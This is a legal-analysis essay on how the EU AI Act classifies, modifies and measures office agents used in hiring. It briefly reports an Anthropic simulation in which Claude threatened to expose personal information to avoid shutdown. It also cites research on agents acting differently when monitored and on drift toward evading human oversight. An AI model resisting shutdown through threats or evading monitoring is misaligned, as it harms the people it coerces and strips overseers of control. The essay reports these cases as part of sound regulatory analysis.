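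DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, disagrees and says that systems under proper human oversight should generally not be high-risk. Its position has some appeal for agents, because an agent that stops to ask for approval is safer than one that does not, yet under paragraph 70 this difference does not affect how the product is classified. But approval can easily become a formality. A manager who is shown 190 proposed rejections can approve them all with one "send all" button and still count as having reviewed every case. The European Commission describes this problem in its example of software for background checks, where a person formally reviews each file but the software's risk scores heavily influence who advances. An evaluation counts if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by putting some applicants higher on a list, even if it does not determine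 who gets the job.

The timing of the assessment is also a problem. Paragraph 78 puts it before sale, so a high-risk system must meet all the requirements before anyone has used it. This is sensible for a CV classifier, which will be used in much the same way a year later. But when the office agent goes on sale, nobody has yet thought of using it for the warehouse vacancy.

BSA goes too far in concluding that a general-purpose system cannot meet the high-risk criteria at the time of sale, and that the assessment belongs to whoever later picks a high-risk use. A provider whose launch video shows its agent shortlisting candidates knows at launch that hiring is one of the uses. BSA's argument is more reasonable for a provider that learns of the use only afterwards. Paragraph 78 does not explain what should happen when a year of customer support tickets shows that a third of customers use the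 agent to hire, although every document still excludes that use.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed purpose can still escape the category through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
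- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Meeting one of these conditions is enough, and the provider need not prove separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, though under the draft it must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database.

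Many of the European Commission's recruitment examples are things the office agent does. Sending applicants a personalised acknowledgement is a narrow procedural task, and so is proposing interview times. Checking whether a lawyer belongs to the bar association also qualifies if the software only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". Scoring or ranking applications does not qualify, and neither does sorting material into "useful" and "less useful", because both involve a judgement about the data.

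BSA objects to this last point. It wants the exemption to cover software that decides whether an applicant has the required experience, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. The Commission treats a very similar tool as high-risk, one that searches websites and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria. The Commission seems right, because such software determines whose applications get serious attention. BSA's version would also exempt many ordinary CV classifiers, the systems this part of Annex III most obviously targets.

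Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills is exempt. If the software works out the required skills itself from a general description of the job, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because those requirements help determine who can succeed. This distinction is awkward for agents because companies sell them on the promise that the user can state a goal and leave the details to the software. The more of those details an agent works out, the weaker the case for exempting it.

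The office agent as a whole cannot claim the exemption, because Article 6(3) applies to a system and not to its separate steps. An agent that sends acknowledgements and also ranks applicants cannot be exempt for the acknowledgements alone. A company could try to sell an agent that only schedules interviews, but that agent may not be exempt either, because in paragraph 90 of the draft the European Commission denies the exemption to systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this covers even a scheduling tool that influences no decision, which conflicts with the treatment of separable functions in paragraph 76. The cross-reference in paragraph 90 also points to a passage about natural persons, so the wording may be careless.

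### The exception for profiling

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The AI Act borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides that definition into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but ranking 200 applicants by their suitability for a warehouse job clearly is. The office agent would therefore be high-risk even if its provider could describe the ranking as preparatory.

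The rule on profiling is where the law comes closest to classifying a system by what it does. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it "performs profiling", whatever its provider intended. In its draft, the European Commission instead tells providers to determine whether the system "is intended to be used to evaluate personal aspects". The two tests give the same result for a classifier, which does what its developer built it to do, but they can give different results for an agent. Suppose a company sells an agent only for booking interviews, and the agent looks up candidates online, guesses which of them are unlikely to turn up, and gives those people the least convenient times. The agent has profiled them, although nobody intended it to. The provider loses the exemption under the Act's wording but might keep it under the Commission's.

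The Act's wording protects applicants better, but it is harder for providers to comply with. Before sale, a provider that relies on the exemption must explain in writing why its system does not profile anyone. It can hardly do so for an agent with web access and open-ended instructions, though it could for an agent that sees only calendars and candidates' available times.

### The American test of intended use

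Medical device law in the United States also depends on the maker's intention, but regulators there may use a wider range of evidence to establish it. The Food and Drug Administration's rule (21 CFR 801.4) defines "intended uses" as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, sales representatives' remarks, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It may even consider the company's knowledge that customers use the product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises. Since 2021, the rule has made clear that this knowledge alone does not establish intent if the FDA has authorised the device for one use and healthcare providers choose another.

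The FDA applied this approach in a July 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband. WHOOP presented a feature that estimates blood pressure as a wellness tool. The FDA treated the feature as a medical device because, it said, estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy for some wellness products of this kind, but it can still infer a product's purpose from what the product does, even if the maker describes it differently.

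Under the American test, if an office agent's documents all exclude hiring, an authority could still ask whether the agent comes with a connection to applicant-tracking software and whether sales staff demonstrate it on CVs. An EU authority could consider some of this too, because Article 3(12) covers the provider's statements and technical documentation, and paragraph 12 refers to the product's positioning and capabilities. The two approaches differ most clearly on actual use. Records showing that customers screen applicants every day would be evidence of intent in the US, though perhaps not sufficient evidence. They do not fit easily into the EU definition because they are not "information supplied by the provider" in its instructions, sales material or technical documentation.

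Borrowing the American test would narrow the loophole for providers whose exclusions are a pretence. It would help less with sincere providers, because a general agent's design suits hiring no better than many other tasks, and so is weak evidence of what its maker intended. Counting knowledge as evidence would also give providers a reason not to find out how customers use their agents.

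## Substantial modification: when an agent that changes becomes a new product

A provider assesses a high-risk agent before sale, but the agent can go on changing for years afterwards. The AI Act deals with later changes through the term "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), in the European Commission's online text, "a change to an AI system" after it goes on the market or into service is substantial if it meets two conditions:

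- The change "is not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that the provider carried out.
- As a result, "the compliance of the AI system with the requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 (the essential requirements) "is affected", or the system's intended purpose is no longer the one that the provider assessed.

The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. The provider of a recruitment system would again carry out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

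### A finished product that someone alters

The rule comes from EU product law, where it typically applies to a finished product that someone later alters. If the owner of a factory press fits a stronger motor, the old safety papers no longer describe the press, so the law treats it as a new product. *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act applies the same idea to AI. If a change of operating system or software architecture may affect compliance, the system counts as "a new AI system".

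*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the rule on substantial modification to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on product law. Under the guide, an altered product is new if three conditions are met: the change affects its performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard changes or the risk grows; and someone makes the product available again. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The manufacturer need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect.

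Nannini and colleagues call the mismatch between this test and agents "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". The test suits firmware updates and patches, which arrive on a particular day, whereas an agent may change continuously. They also doubt whether anyone makes an agent available again when it starts behaving differently at a customer's office. The AI Act largely removes this second difficulty, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using the system, but the problem of continuous change remains.

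It is also unclear what "affected" means. The word more likely covers any change after which the old assessment no longer proves compliance than only changes that make a system non-compliant. Under the narrower reading, a new assessment would be pointless because the system would be bound to fail. Schnurr suggests looking for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. His examples show that the line is unclear even for ordinary CV-screening classifiers. An employer that lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page may change the system's risks without touching the code or the training data.

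Under Article 43(4), changes that a system learns after sale are not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed these changes, and learning means "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This rule suits a classifier that adjusts itself to new data within set error limits, but it suits an agent less well because the provider may know that the agent will learn but not what it will learn.

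### Four changes to the office agent

Suppose the office agent's provider accepts that recruitment is one of the agent's intended uses and has assessed the agent as a high-risk system. (An agent outside that category has no initial assessment to compare later changes with.) The table shows how Article 3(23) would probably apply to four later changes.

| Change | Who makes it | Foreseen? | New assessment due? |
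|---|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The supplier releases it and the agent's provider adopts it | The update usually is, but its effects are not | Yes, unless the provider planned for updates and the new version passes the planned tests |
| Accumulated memory | Nobody in particular, as the agent saves notes while it works | The feature is, but the contents are not | Only if the notes take its treatment of applicants outside the limits the provider assessed |
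| A new tool | The provider or the employer | Yes, if the provider assessed the tool in advance | Yes, if the tool is unassessed and affects how the agent screens people |
| A tool or strategy the agent finds itself | The agent | No | Doubtful, because the software may not have changed |

Providers expect new models but can't know how the next one will rank warehouse applicants. If that expectation were enough to exempt an update, no model update would ever count as a substantial modification. The provider should therefore have to plan the test as well as the update, for example by adopting a new model only if it ranks a fixed set of applications as accurately and fairly as the old one. Such a plan fails if the supplier changes the model without notice, but the provider can guard against this by contract. Since July 2026, Article 25(4) has expressly included suppliers of AI models among those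 who must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system.

A different threshold applies to companies that adapt the model itself. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. This threshold doesn't help much in deciding whether an agent has changed, because fine-tuning with far less computing power could alter who reaches the shortlist.

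An agent's results can also change because of an update to someone else's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor improves the software that scores patients' risk before surgery. The vendor planned the update, so it is probably not substantial. But another vendor's alarm software on the ward relies on the old scores, and may now work less well although nobody has updated it. The same could happen if the office agent relied on another firm's ranking agent. Article 3(23) does not settle which of the two systems has changed.

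Changes to an agent's memory are harder to assess than model updates because they have no release date. Suppose the manager turns down several applicants with long commutes, and the agent saves a note that the manager prefers local people and ranks the next 200 applicants accordingly. Article 3(23) does not require anyone to have decided on the change, so the note can count as a substantial modification. It also fits Recital 128's description of learning, even though the model stays the same. The provider could use the allowance for learning systems if it had set and tested limits, such as letting the agent remember preferences about meeting times but not about applicants. Without such limits, each customer's agent may change in slightly different ways, and the provider may have to reassess each one.

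A single note is rarely a substantial modification, but a hundred together might be. Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, covered "a modification or a series of modifications", whereas the final definition mentions only "a change". A provider could therefore argue that each note counts separately. The rule's purpose suggests counting them together, since their combined effect can make the old assessment obsolete. Schnurr proposes that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he warns of the extra burden.

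The term is easiest to apply to new tools, because someone adds a tool on a known date and a tester can examine what it does. In Schnurr's main example, a retailer adds video analysis to a CV-screening system and also starts using the system to judge staff for promotion, with data nobody had tested it on. He thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. Connecting the office agent to a second calendar would not be one.

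The fourth change is in the agent's behaviour alone. Suppose the agent, looking for reliable warehouse staff, starts looking up applicants online and marks down anyone who has complained about an employer. It already had web access, and nobody altered its model, memory or tools. Arguably there has been no "change to an AI system", only behaviour that the original assessment missed. On this reading, the provider must correct the agent under its duty to monitor products after sale, but does not have a new product to assess. That duty gives the applicants some protection, provided that the provider notices the behaviour.

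The distinction between altered software and altered behaviour also matters for agents already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. These agents are exempt until their design changes significantly. New memories and habits probably don't change the design, so an agent's behaviour could change a great deal without ending its exemption.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what an agent does without a deliberate update. Examples given by Nannini and colleagues include new ways of combining tools, memory that builds up across sessions, and strategies for getting round human oversight. They start from the provider's duty to show that a high-risk agent stays within its assessed behaviour. Two runs of the same agent differ even without drift, so a provider that does not record which tools, memories and rules applied to each run cannot tell drift from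 ordinary variation. It therefore cannot tell whether a substantial modification has occurred, or show that it is monitoring the agent properly and meeting the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so the paper's argument is better read as a prediction that such agents will be unable to comply once the requirements take effect. Adam Leon Smith, one of the paper's nine co-authors, was premature in calling this "the legal position now" in a short summary of the paper.

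The conclusion follows if the drift is untraceable, but the paper gives reasons to doubt that most drift is. It cites a study by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents and found it detectable in principle, although it follows irregular paths that current monitoring tends to miss. Nannini and colleagues also propose that the provider save the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, raise an automatic alert when the behaviour strays too far, and follow a written procedure for deciding whether Article 3(23) applies. For example, the office agent's provider could run the same 200 test applications through the agent fifty times before sale and fifty times each month afterwards, with its current memory. If the later shortlists fell well outside the range of the first fifty, the agent would have drifted.

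Such tests would not reveal that the agent searches for applicants online unless the test applicants had an online presence. They may also miss tampering with an agent's memory if its effects appear only under conditions the tester never reproduces. Customers may refuse to let a provider inspect memories full of personal data. Nannini and colleagues add that validated methods for evaluating groups of agents barely exist, so their premise is stronger for several firms' agents working together than for one office agent. For a single agent, drift is untraceable mostly because the provider did not build in record-keeping, so the duty is hard but not impossible to meet.

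A provider might also reply that it can assess a range of permitted behaviour in advance and keep the agent within it, without having to predict everything the agent will do. Article 3(23) supports this, since it excludes changes that the provider foresaw. Nannini and colleagues accept the point for an agent that chooses among documented and tested tools. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

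The reply works well for limits that software can enforce. An agent without web access cannot look up applicants online, whatever strategy it develops. The reply works less well for the quality of the agent's judgement. No permission setting stops an agent from gradually favouring younger applicants, so the provider still has to measure that. A wide envelope of permitted changes also needs more testing. A provider that permits "any website" has named web use without really foreseeing it. If naming a change were enough, a provider could write that the agent may change in any way and never assess it again.

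### How an employer becomes a provider

A customer that changes an agent may take over the provider's duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* treats a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
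- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that connects the assessed office agent to untested video analysis software could fall under the second case. The employer would then have to manage the agent's risks, document how the agent works and carry out the conformity assessment. Under Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the agents its other customers use.

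The original provider must still help. It already had a duty to cooperate, and the Omnibus added that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. An employer would find it very hard to assess someone else's agent without these.

However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The Omnibus kept this exception. A clear and consistent exclusion of hiring can therefore both keep the office agent out of the high-risk category and, if an employer uses it for hiring anyway, free the provider from helping that employer. The employer would then have to carry out a full assessment of software whose design and training it cannot examine. That may well be impossible,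 so the employer's only safe course is not to use the agent for hiring.

The employer might try to get help under Article 25(4) instead, since the duty to make a written agreement has no matching exception. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a provider that has ruled out high-risk changes must still cooperate when its system becomes a component of someone else's high-risk system. An employer has a reasonable case if it builds a recruitment platform around the office agent, but a weaker one if it only types an instruction, because the agent is then the whole system and not a component.

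### Whether one instruction is enough

If the provider sells the agent for "any office task" and excludes nothing, the manager's instruction to fill the warehouse vacancy does not change the agent's intended purpose. On the Commission's draft reading, that purpose already included hiring, so the employer remains a deployer. The difficult case is an agent whose provider has clearly excluded hiring.

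CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* discusses a similar case, in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it. A rejected applicant might discover the screening through a data protection request. The fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

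The wording of the Act gives some support to a stricter test. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a manager who types an instruction does not rewrite the provider's documents. Article 25 expressly includes deployers, so they must be able to modify the purpose somehow, but the Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from it. If every departure modified the purpose, there would be little misuse left for that term to describe. Schnurr adds that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. (His paper is part of a project supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which sell or use such systems.)

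On the other hand, the agent affects the 200 applicants in the same way whether the manager uses it once or every week. The manager also acts for the employer, and choosing software to select staff looks like a decision about what the software is for. This argument is weaker if the employer had forbidden such use and trained its staff accordingly.

Giving the agent one instruction probably does not make the employer a provider, but saving a hiring template, connecting the agent to applicant-tracking software or adopting a personnel policy that relies on it probably would. For Schnurr, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system is a clear case, but one whose personnel staff occasionally use a general assistant to compare candidates is not. A high threshold for becoming a provider leaves some applicants unprotected, while a low one imposes duties that employers may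 be unable to meet.

Neither threshold helps when the agent itself chooses the use. If the manager asks only for enough warehouse staff by Monday and the agent decides to rank old applications, no person has modified the agent's purpose. Schnurr concludes that this part of Article 25 is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

Article 96 of the Act, as recently amended, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, the AI Office was to develop several sets of guidelines during 2026. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification as forthcoming. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), written after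 the Omnibus appeared in July, discusses draft guidelines on high-risk classification and transparency instead.

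## Accuracy and consistency: declaring a score for work with no single right answer

A provider can tell whether an agent has drifted only if it measured the agent's performance before sale. Article 15 of the AI Act requires such a measurement for high-risk systems and makes the provider publish the result. Its first three paragraphs, in the European Commission's online text, contain these rules:

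- High-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".
- The Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", together with measurement authorities and other interested parties.
- The instructions for use must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics".

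The Act does not define accuracy or consistency, but Article 3(18) defines "performance" as a system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose". Annex IV, which Spain's AI supervisor AESIA (2025) quotes in a non-binding guide to accuracy, requires the technical documentation to give the overall accuracy the provider expects "in relation to its intended purpose" and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom customers will use the system.

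### A measure for labelled test sets

The Act's idea of accuracy goes back to the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group that the Commission appointed. The guidelines, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, describe accuracy as "an AI system's ability to make correct judgements". The group's first example was the ability "to correctly classify information into the proper categories", followed by the ability to make correct predictions, recommendations and decisions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, see these guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act. They also quote the 2021 impact assessment, in which the Commission reasoned that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". The Commission still included the requirement, to make substandard companies improve.

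A judgement can be correct only if there is a way to determine the right one. For a classifier, the labels in the test set provide the right answers, and the usual method of measuring accuracy depends closely on them, as AESIA's guide shows. In one of its two running examples, software sorts complaints into true and false ones, and the provider measures it on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart. The guide also advises providers to write tests that pair each kind of input with the expected output, but no such list is possible for an agent.

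Suppose 40 of the 200 warehouse applicants are qualified. A classifier flags 50 people, 32 of whom are qualified. The office agent, which handles the whole vacancy, takes 30 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time.

| Figure | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: accuracy | 87% | It sorts 174 of the 200 people correctly (32 qualified, 142 unqualified). |
| Classifier: precision | 64% | Of the 50 people it flags, 32 are qualified. |
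| Classifier: recall | 80% | It flags 32 of the 40 qualified people. |
| Agent: one step | 99% | This is the assumption. |
| Agent: the whole task | 74% | 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times |
| Agent: eight whole tasks in a row | 9% | 0.99 multiplied by itself 240 times |

The classifier's accuracy is 87%, but software that rejected everyone would score 80%, because 160 of the 200 applicants are unqualified. AESIA recommends comparing a system with trivial alternatives like this one, though not only with them. An employer with little time for interviews will care about precision, since 18 of the 50 people flagged are unsuitable. A qualified applicant will care about recall, since the classifier misses 8 of the 40 qualified applicants.

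The agent's figures are based on the assumptions that any wrong step spoils the task and that an error in one step does not change the chance of an error in the next. Real agents violate both assumptions. They sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which raises the success rate, and sometimes carry an early misreading through the later steps. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. If the agent always succeeded with 74 out of 100 vacancies and always failed with the other 26, its success rate would still be 74%, but its chance of handling a randomly chosen vacancy correctly eight times in a row would also be 74%.

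### Which number the provider must declare

A provider could truthfully declare that its agent is 99% accurate. It could also claim more than 99.99% by running each task eight times and counting the task as a success if any run worked. Article 15(3) does not expressly rule out either figure. It requires "relevant" metrics, in the plural, but doesn't name any.

The rest of the Act suggests that providers should declare the whole-task figure of 74%. Annex IV ties accuracy to the intended purpose, and a hiring agent's purpose is to fill vacancies rather than complete single steps. Recital 74 in the preamble, which AESIA also quotes, urges providers to communicate performance figures without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". An employer who reads "99%" would probably expect the agent to fail on about one vacancy in a hundred, but it actually fails on about one in four.

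The whole-task figure hides the step that matters most to the applicants, which is the shortlist that decides who gets an interview. A tester can score the shortlist much like a classifier's output, so the provider should also declare its precision and recall and document how accurate it is for different groups. Nolte and colleagues support this kind of breakdown, since they read Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then aggregate the results. The provider has to aggregate carefully, because averaging thirty steps at 99% accuracy gives 99%, while multiplying them accounts for how errors compound and gives 74%.

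The 9% figure is the hardest to classify. It describes how dependable the agent is over repeated tasks, which is closer to consistency than to accuracy. Article 15(1) requires consistency, but Article 15(3) only requires the instructions for use to declare accuracy, so a provider could argue that it need not disclose this figure. Recital 74 suggests otherwise because it refers to "performance metrics" in general, but a recital cannot create a duty that the article leaves out.

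### Four difficulties in scoring an agent

All these figures assume that someone can tell a correct run from an incorrect one. This is hard with agents for four reasons: people may disagree about the right answer, there may be many acceptable ways to reach it, the agent may reach a good result by bad means, and its score may depend on the tools and setting of the test. Some of these problems undermine the legal term more than others.

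#### No agreed correct answer

Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single allocation is unambiguously correct. Hiring has the same problem, because two experienced recruiters may disagree about which applicants are qualified. This already affects CV classifiers, since the labels in their test sets come from people who could disagree. Evaluating an agent requires many more such judgements, such as whether a rejection email was tactful or whether the agent was right to wait another day for a reply.

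Even a simple task may have an unreliable answer key. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers by changing bookings or issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the team kept only the other 26. The same agents scored significantly higher on accuracy with the corrected set. A provider that declared a score from the original test would have understated its agent's accuracy.

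When there is no answer key, people can judge the finished work. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, evaluators compare what the agent delivers with a professional's work. The office agent's provider could similarly show recruiters two unlabelled shortlists, one from the agent and one from a colleague, and declare the percentage of cases in which they find the agent's at least as good. That percentage is only as reliable as the judges, and recruiters who share a prejudice would approve a shortlist that reflects it. The provider should at least declare how often the judges agreed with one another.

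#### Many acceptable paths

Good runs can take different routes, so a tester who compares each run with a single reference sequence of steps would mark some good runs as failures.

Article 15(1) requires a system to perform consistently "in those respects", meaning accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An agent that takes its steps in a different order each time does not breach this requirement if its success rate stays the same. But the path still matters for supervision, because an agent that works differently every time is harder for an auditor to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure the similarity of paths separately from the similarity of results, and suggest leaving out the path measure for open-ended creative work. They found that agents tend to choose similar types of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

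#### A good result by bad means

Suppose the office agent searches the applicants' social media for signs of illness, then fills the vacancy with a well-qualified person. Any test that checks only the result would count this as a success. The definition of performance in Article 3(18) has the same weakness, because it covers whether the system achieves its purpose but not how.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an extreme case, an experiment in which Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company and told it to advance a broad goal, such as American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not pursue the goal while switched off, so it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a model's stated reasoning may differ from the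 reasoning that shaped its behaviour, so asking the agent to explain itself does not solve the problem.

Testers can instead examine the record of what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the full record of each airline conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get round the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were minor. The paper reports these results separately from its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average.

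Article 15(3) does not clearly require a provider to declare such violations, so a provider can declare excellent accuracy for an agent that often misbehaves. Article 9 narrows this gap by requiring providers of high-risk agents to manage risks to fundamental rights, and an agent that searches for signs of illness creates such a risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which may leave out harms that emerge unexpectedly in use.

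#### Scores that depend on tools and setting

Anthropic's vending-machine trials are the clearest example. In the first, which lost money, the agent offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. For the second, Anthropic used better models and added another agent as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues report that results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but that the same system did badly at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it ordered live fish. A good result in one office may therefore not predict the result in another. Because Anthropic changed the models and the supervision together, the trials can't show which of the two helped.

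An agent's accuracy can also depend on its tools. A provider may test the office agent with a tidy calendar and a well-organised inbox, then sell it to an employer whose calendar and inbox are a mess. AESIA advises providers to state the settings and the ranges of inputs and outputs for which a declared accuracy holds. A provider can do this if it sells the agent for use in hiring with two named calendar systems, but not if it sells the agent for "any office task" with whatever software the customer connects.

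Broad marketing also makes an overall score arbitrary. Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of calendar tasks and 50% of hiring tasks. Its overall success rate is 86% if nine in ten test tasks concern calendars and the rest concern hiring, but 70% if the test is split evenly. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that excludes nothing has put every high-risk use within the agent's intended purpose. The provider would need a separate score for each of these uses, because an employer could learn very little about the agent's performance in hiring from an average over all of them.

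Laboratory scores are also open to doubt because an agent may act differently when it is being tested. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents followed instructions when they expected to be monitored and behaved differently otherwise. A CV classifier cannot do this, and the usual remedy of testing on more examples would not help if the agent recognises all of them as tests.

### Consistent from run to run, or from month to month

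The study by Rabanser and colleagues contains the most direct evidence on whether agents behave consistently. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of the 26 airline tasks and at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words, so that any remaining variation had other causes, such as tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

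They calculate the consistency of results on one task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. If all five runs succeed, or all five fail, the score is 1. If three succeed, it is 0.04. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Many models also did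 worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

These results come from two tests, and the researchers used only one set of surrounding software for each, so other agents built on the same models might do better or worse. Most of the models will also be older than those on sale when the high-risk duties begin. But tasks with a definite answer are probably easier to repeat successfully than filling a vacancy, so the study may overstate how consistently an agent like the office agent would perform.

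Whether such variation breaches Article 15(1) depends on what "consistently" means. Nolte and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often measure how much a metric such as accuracy varies over time, and that low variation could count as consistent performance. On that reading, an agent that succeeds with 74% of vacancies in January and 74% in June is consistent. Yet the same agent might shortlist an applicant on Monday and reject the identical application on Tuesday, which the monthly average would not show.

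The words "throughout their lifecycle" favour reading the rule as being about change over time. But the rule's purpose includes protecting fundamental rights, which is a good reason to count variation between runs too, at least when it affects who gets an interview. The issue rarely arises with a classifier, because it normally gives the same CV the same label unless someone updates it.

A duty to produce identical results every time would be nearly impossible for an agent built on a language model to meet, since results varied in the study even without deliberate randomness. Nolte and colleagues accept that some variation is unavoidable and that the tolerable amount depends on the context. A provider could, for example, require that an unchanged application get the same result in at least 95 of 100 runs. If the agent falls short, the provider can make it rank the applications several times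 and combine the rankings, or pass borderline applicants to a person. Both take time and money, so this duty would still be hard to meet, but possible.

### Whether the freedom to choose a metric is a loophole

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures "conceptually ill-suited" to agents. They argue that Article 15 regulates performance through stand-ins such as accuracy and never requires an agent to carry out a task in the way people expect. These stand-ins work for image recognition or credit scoring, where testers can fix the task and the right answers in advance. Testers cannot do this for many agent tasks, and consistency does not help, because in practice they measure it as variation in the same unsuitable scores. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what regulators need.

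The best reply comes from Nolte and colleagues, although they were not writing about agents in particular. They distinguish accuracy as a specific calculation, the share of correct predictions, from accuracy as an objective, which is good performance. Because Article 15(3) refers separately to accuracy and to "accuracy metrics", they conclude that the Act means the objective and lets the provider choose the metric. Even for a classifier, the provider might prefer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 71% in the warehouse example. For an agent, the provider could choose the share of vacancies that independent recruiters consider well handled.

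This reply answers much of the criticism. The wording of Article 15 does not require treating an agent as a classifier, and the impact assessment's concern that a product "actually works" applies to both. The reply also answers most of the argument that providers cannot declare accuracy, because a provider with a reasonably specific purpose can always test the agent on realistic tasks and report how often it succeeded. It does not address agents that get good results by bad means, which a success rate does not reveal unless the provider counts such runs as failures.

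It also creates a new problem, because the provider chooses the metric and wants a high score. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, and point to studies of "fairness hacking", in which developers pick the measure that makes a system look fair. Agents offer more opportunities for this because the provider also decides what counts as success, which vacancies to use in testing, how many attempts the agent gets, and whether a person may intervene in a failing run. The provider then decides what level is "appropriate" and assesses its own compliance.

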